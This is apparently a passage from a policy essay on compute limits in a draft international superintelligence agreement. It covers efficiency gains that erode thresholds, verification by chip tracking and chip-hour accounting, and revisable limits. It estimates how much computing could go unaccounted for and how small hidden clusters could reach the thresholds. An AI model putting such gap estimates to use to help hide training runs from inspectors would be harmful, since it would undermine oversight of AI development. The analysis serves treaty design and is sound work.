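The thresholds in the EU, California and New York trigger duties but do not themselves prohibit anything. A company that exceeds 10^26 operations can keep training if it meets those duties. The draft agreement's strict threshold would ban training at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that level. This is below the estimated compute of two models already public in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

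Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. In Barrett's experiments, groups unsure of the danger threshold would have needed to be similarly cautious, but almost none of them were.

### The line stays put and the danger moves

A ceiling on compute has a problem that warhead ceilings did not have to the same degree. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need

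*C* / *g*^*t*

operations after *t* years.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement a year. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements from just over fivefold to just under twofold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Estimates based on how soon newer models match an earlier leading model's test scores can be much higher, around sixteenfold. Some newer models may have learned from the leading model's answers, so these estimates may overstate how quickly a developer starting from scratch could catch up.

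The table shows what each rate does to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Improvement per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| Sixteenfold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |

Even the strict threshold in the draft agreement would therefore delay this capability by only a few years if efficiency kept improving. That progress might slow, because developers often discover better methods by running large experiments that the agreement would prohibit. But Finke also assumes that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit on training compute, through better data and algorithms.

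To slow this drift, Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions would be much harder to verify than the limit on compute, because a new algorithm can start as a few lines on a whiteboard. Unlike the nuclear ceilings, they would also limit what scientists may study.

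### What inspectors could count

Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could verify such limits. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread one training run over many buildings.

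Chips might eventually report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to account for their time. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 chips and runs them for 30 days. That gives

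5,000 × 30 × 24 = 3.6 million chip-hours.

If the inspectors can verify 3.4 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so the missing hours could hide

200,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

This is below the draft's strict threshold of 10^24, but two such months would exceed it. Even inspectors who could account for 94 per cent of the work could not rule out a violation for long.

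They might narrow the gap by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Another option is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, and severely limit the data passing between groups. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be inefficient for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each chip, and think one version could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years.

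Most of the methods in the study still need years of research. The study's outlook is still fairly optimistic, because greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, whereas Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing access to chips at first. AI chips also handle ordinary business, so companies and their customers would have more reason to object to inspections than the crew of a missile base.

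The draft agreement would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and the strict threshold in about two years. Eight such groups working together could reach the strict threshold in three months if communication between them caused no delay. Their 128 chips would have cost about $4 million in 2025. A state and many companies could therefore afford a hidden project of this size, though it would be far smaller than the largest training runs.

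### Visible lines and dangerous ones

The limits that are easiest to observe may not correspond closely to the danger. A compute ceiling is the most visible of the five, but its connection to harm weakens every year. A biological-weapons capability limit addresses a harm that people fear, but testers struggle to show which side of it a model is on. Human control of nuclear launch is also hard to observe, but this causes less trouble because few leaders want to give up that control. The trade-off between visibility and connection to harm matters most when a party could gain from a breach.

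In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that debates about the Soviet arsenal focused on numerical balances and treaty loopholes and paid too little attention to Soviet goals. He also argues that a similar preference for tangible indicators later complicated American efforts to set red lines for suspect nuclear programmes such as Iran's. Governments could repeat this mistake in an AI agreement if they treated staying below a compute limit as proof that a project was safe.

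Finke finds that accuracy, or how well a condition reflects the real level of risk, also conflicts with verifiability when governments decide whether to relax a limit. He ranks accuracy first, followed by national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order makes sense for lifting a restriction, where a mistake could be catastrophic. For the restriction itself, the case for putting verifiability first is stronger, because parties who suspect undetected cheating have little reason to comply.

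Visibility matters even more when the penalty is severe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. A government might sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or its rival might not know which project would provoke an attack. Limits on chips and compute would reduce these risks, but they would also target some projects that are not dangerous.

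### A fixed prohibition with adjustable limits

Governments could pair a fixed prohibition with technical limits that they revise, to try to get the advantages of both. The prohibition might bar anyone from building a superintelligence before there is good evidence that people can control it. Inspectors would then use a compute ceiling to decide where to look.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon and separately lists chemicals that require declarations and inspections. In 2019, a year after the nerve agent Novichok poisoned several people in Salisbury, England, governments added Novichok agents to the lists. Their use as weapons was already illegal under the general prohibition. An AI agreement with only a compute limit would have no general prohibition to cover a dangerous system built with less compute.

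The draft superintelligence agreement allows governments to change its compute thresholds during negotiations or after it takes effect. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern it. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changes so that the limits can keep up with the technology. Other countries might reasonably object to following limits that two rivals could change without them.

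Finke focuses on how to raise a compute limit as AI becomes safer. He recommends keeping the restrictions for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. The limit could then rise in steps. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers could stockpile chips and ideas for the day it ends, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it.

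The main objection is that a limit people expect to change may stop being a focal point. A negotiator who says "If not here, where?" loses the argument if the other side can point to the next scheduled revision. Geden made a similar point about replacing 2°C with whatever had become feasible. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, compares unenforced red lines to a sign at a shrinking reservoir that forbids drinking below a certain level. Each time the water gets too low, the managers lower the sign and call it "restructuring the baseline".

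Revising a limit need not weaken an agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments repeatedly tightened their limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty became stronger. But they were mostly moving towards zero, which gave them an obvious place to stop. The managers in Manheim's example, by contrast, move their sign because they have already failed to keep the old limit. An AI agreement could guard against such changes by specifying in advance who may change the limit, how often and on what evidence, and by requiring broader support to loosen it than to tighten it.

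The parties could also adopt a formula that lowers the compute ceiling each year to offset improvements in efficiency. The formula would then be the focal point, and nobody would have to renegotiate the number. But the ceiling would depend heavily on the rate chosen. Starting from 10^26 operations, a formula that assumes threefold improvement a year would set the ceiling at 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, while one that assumes sixteenfold improvement would set it at 3.9 × 10^23, about 28 times lower. A government with plenty of chips would have reason to argue for the slower rate, and the parties could not settle the argument with current evidence.
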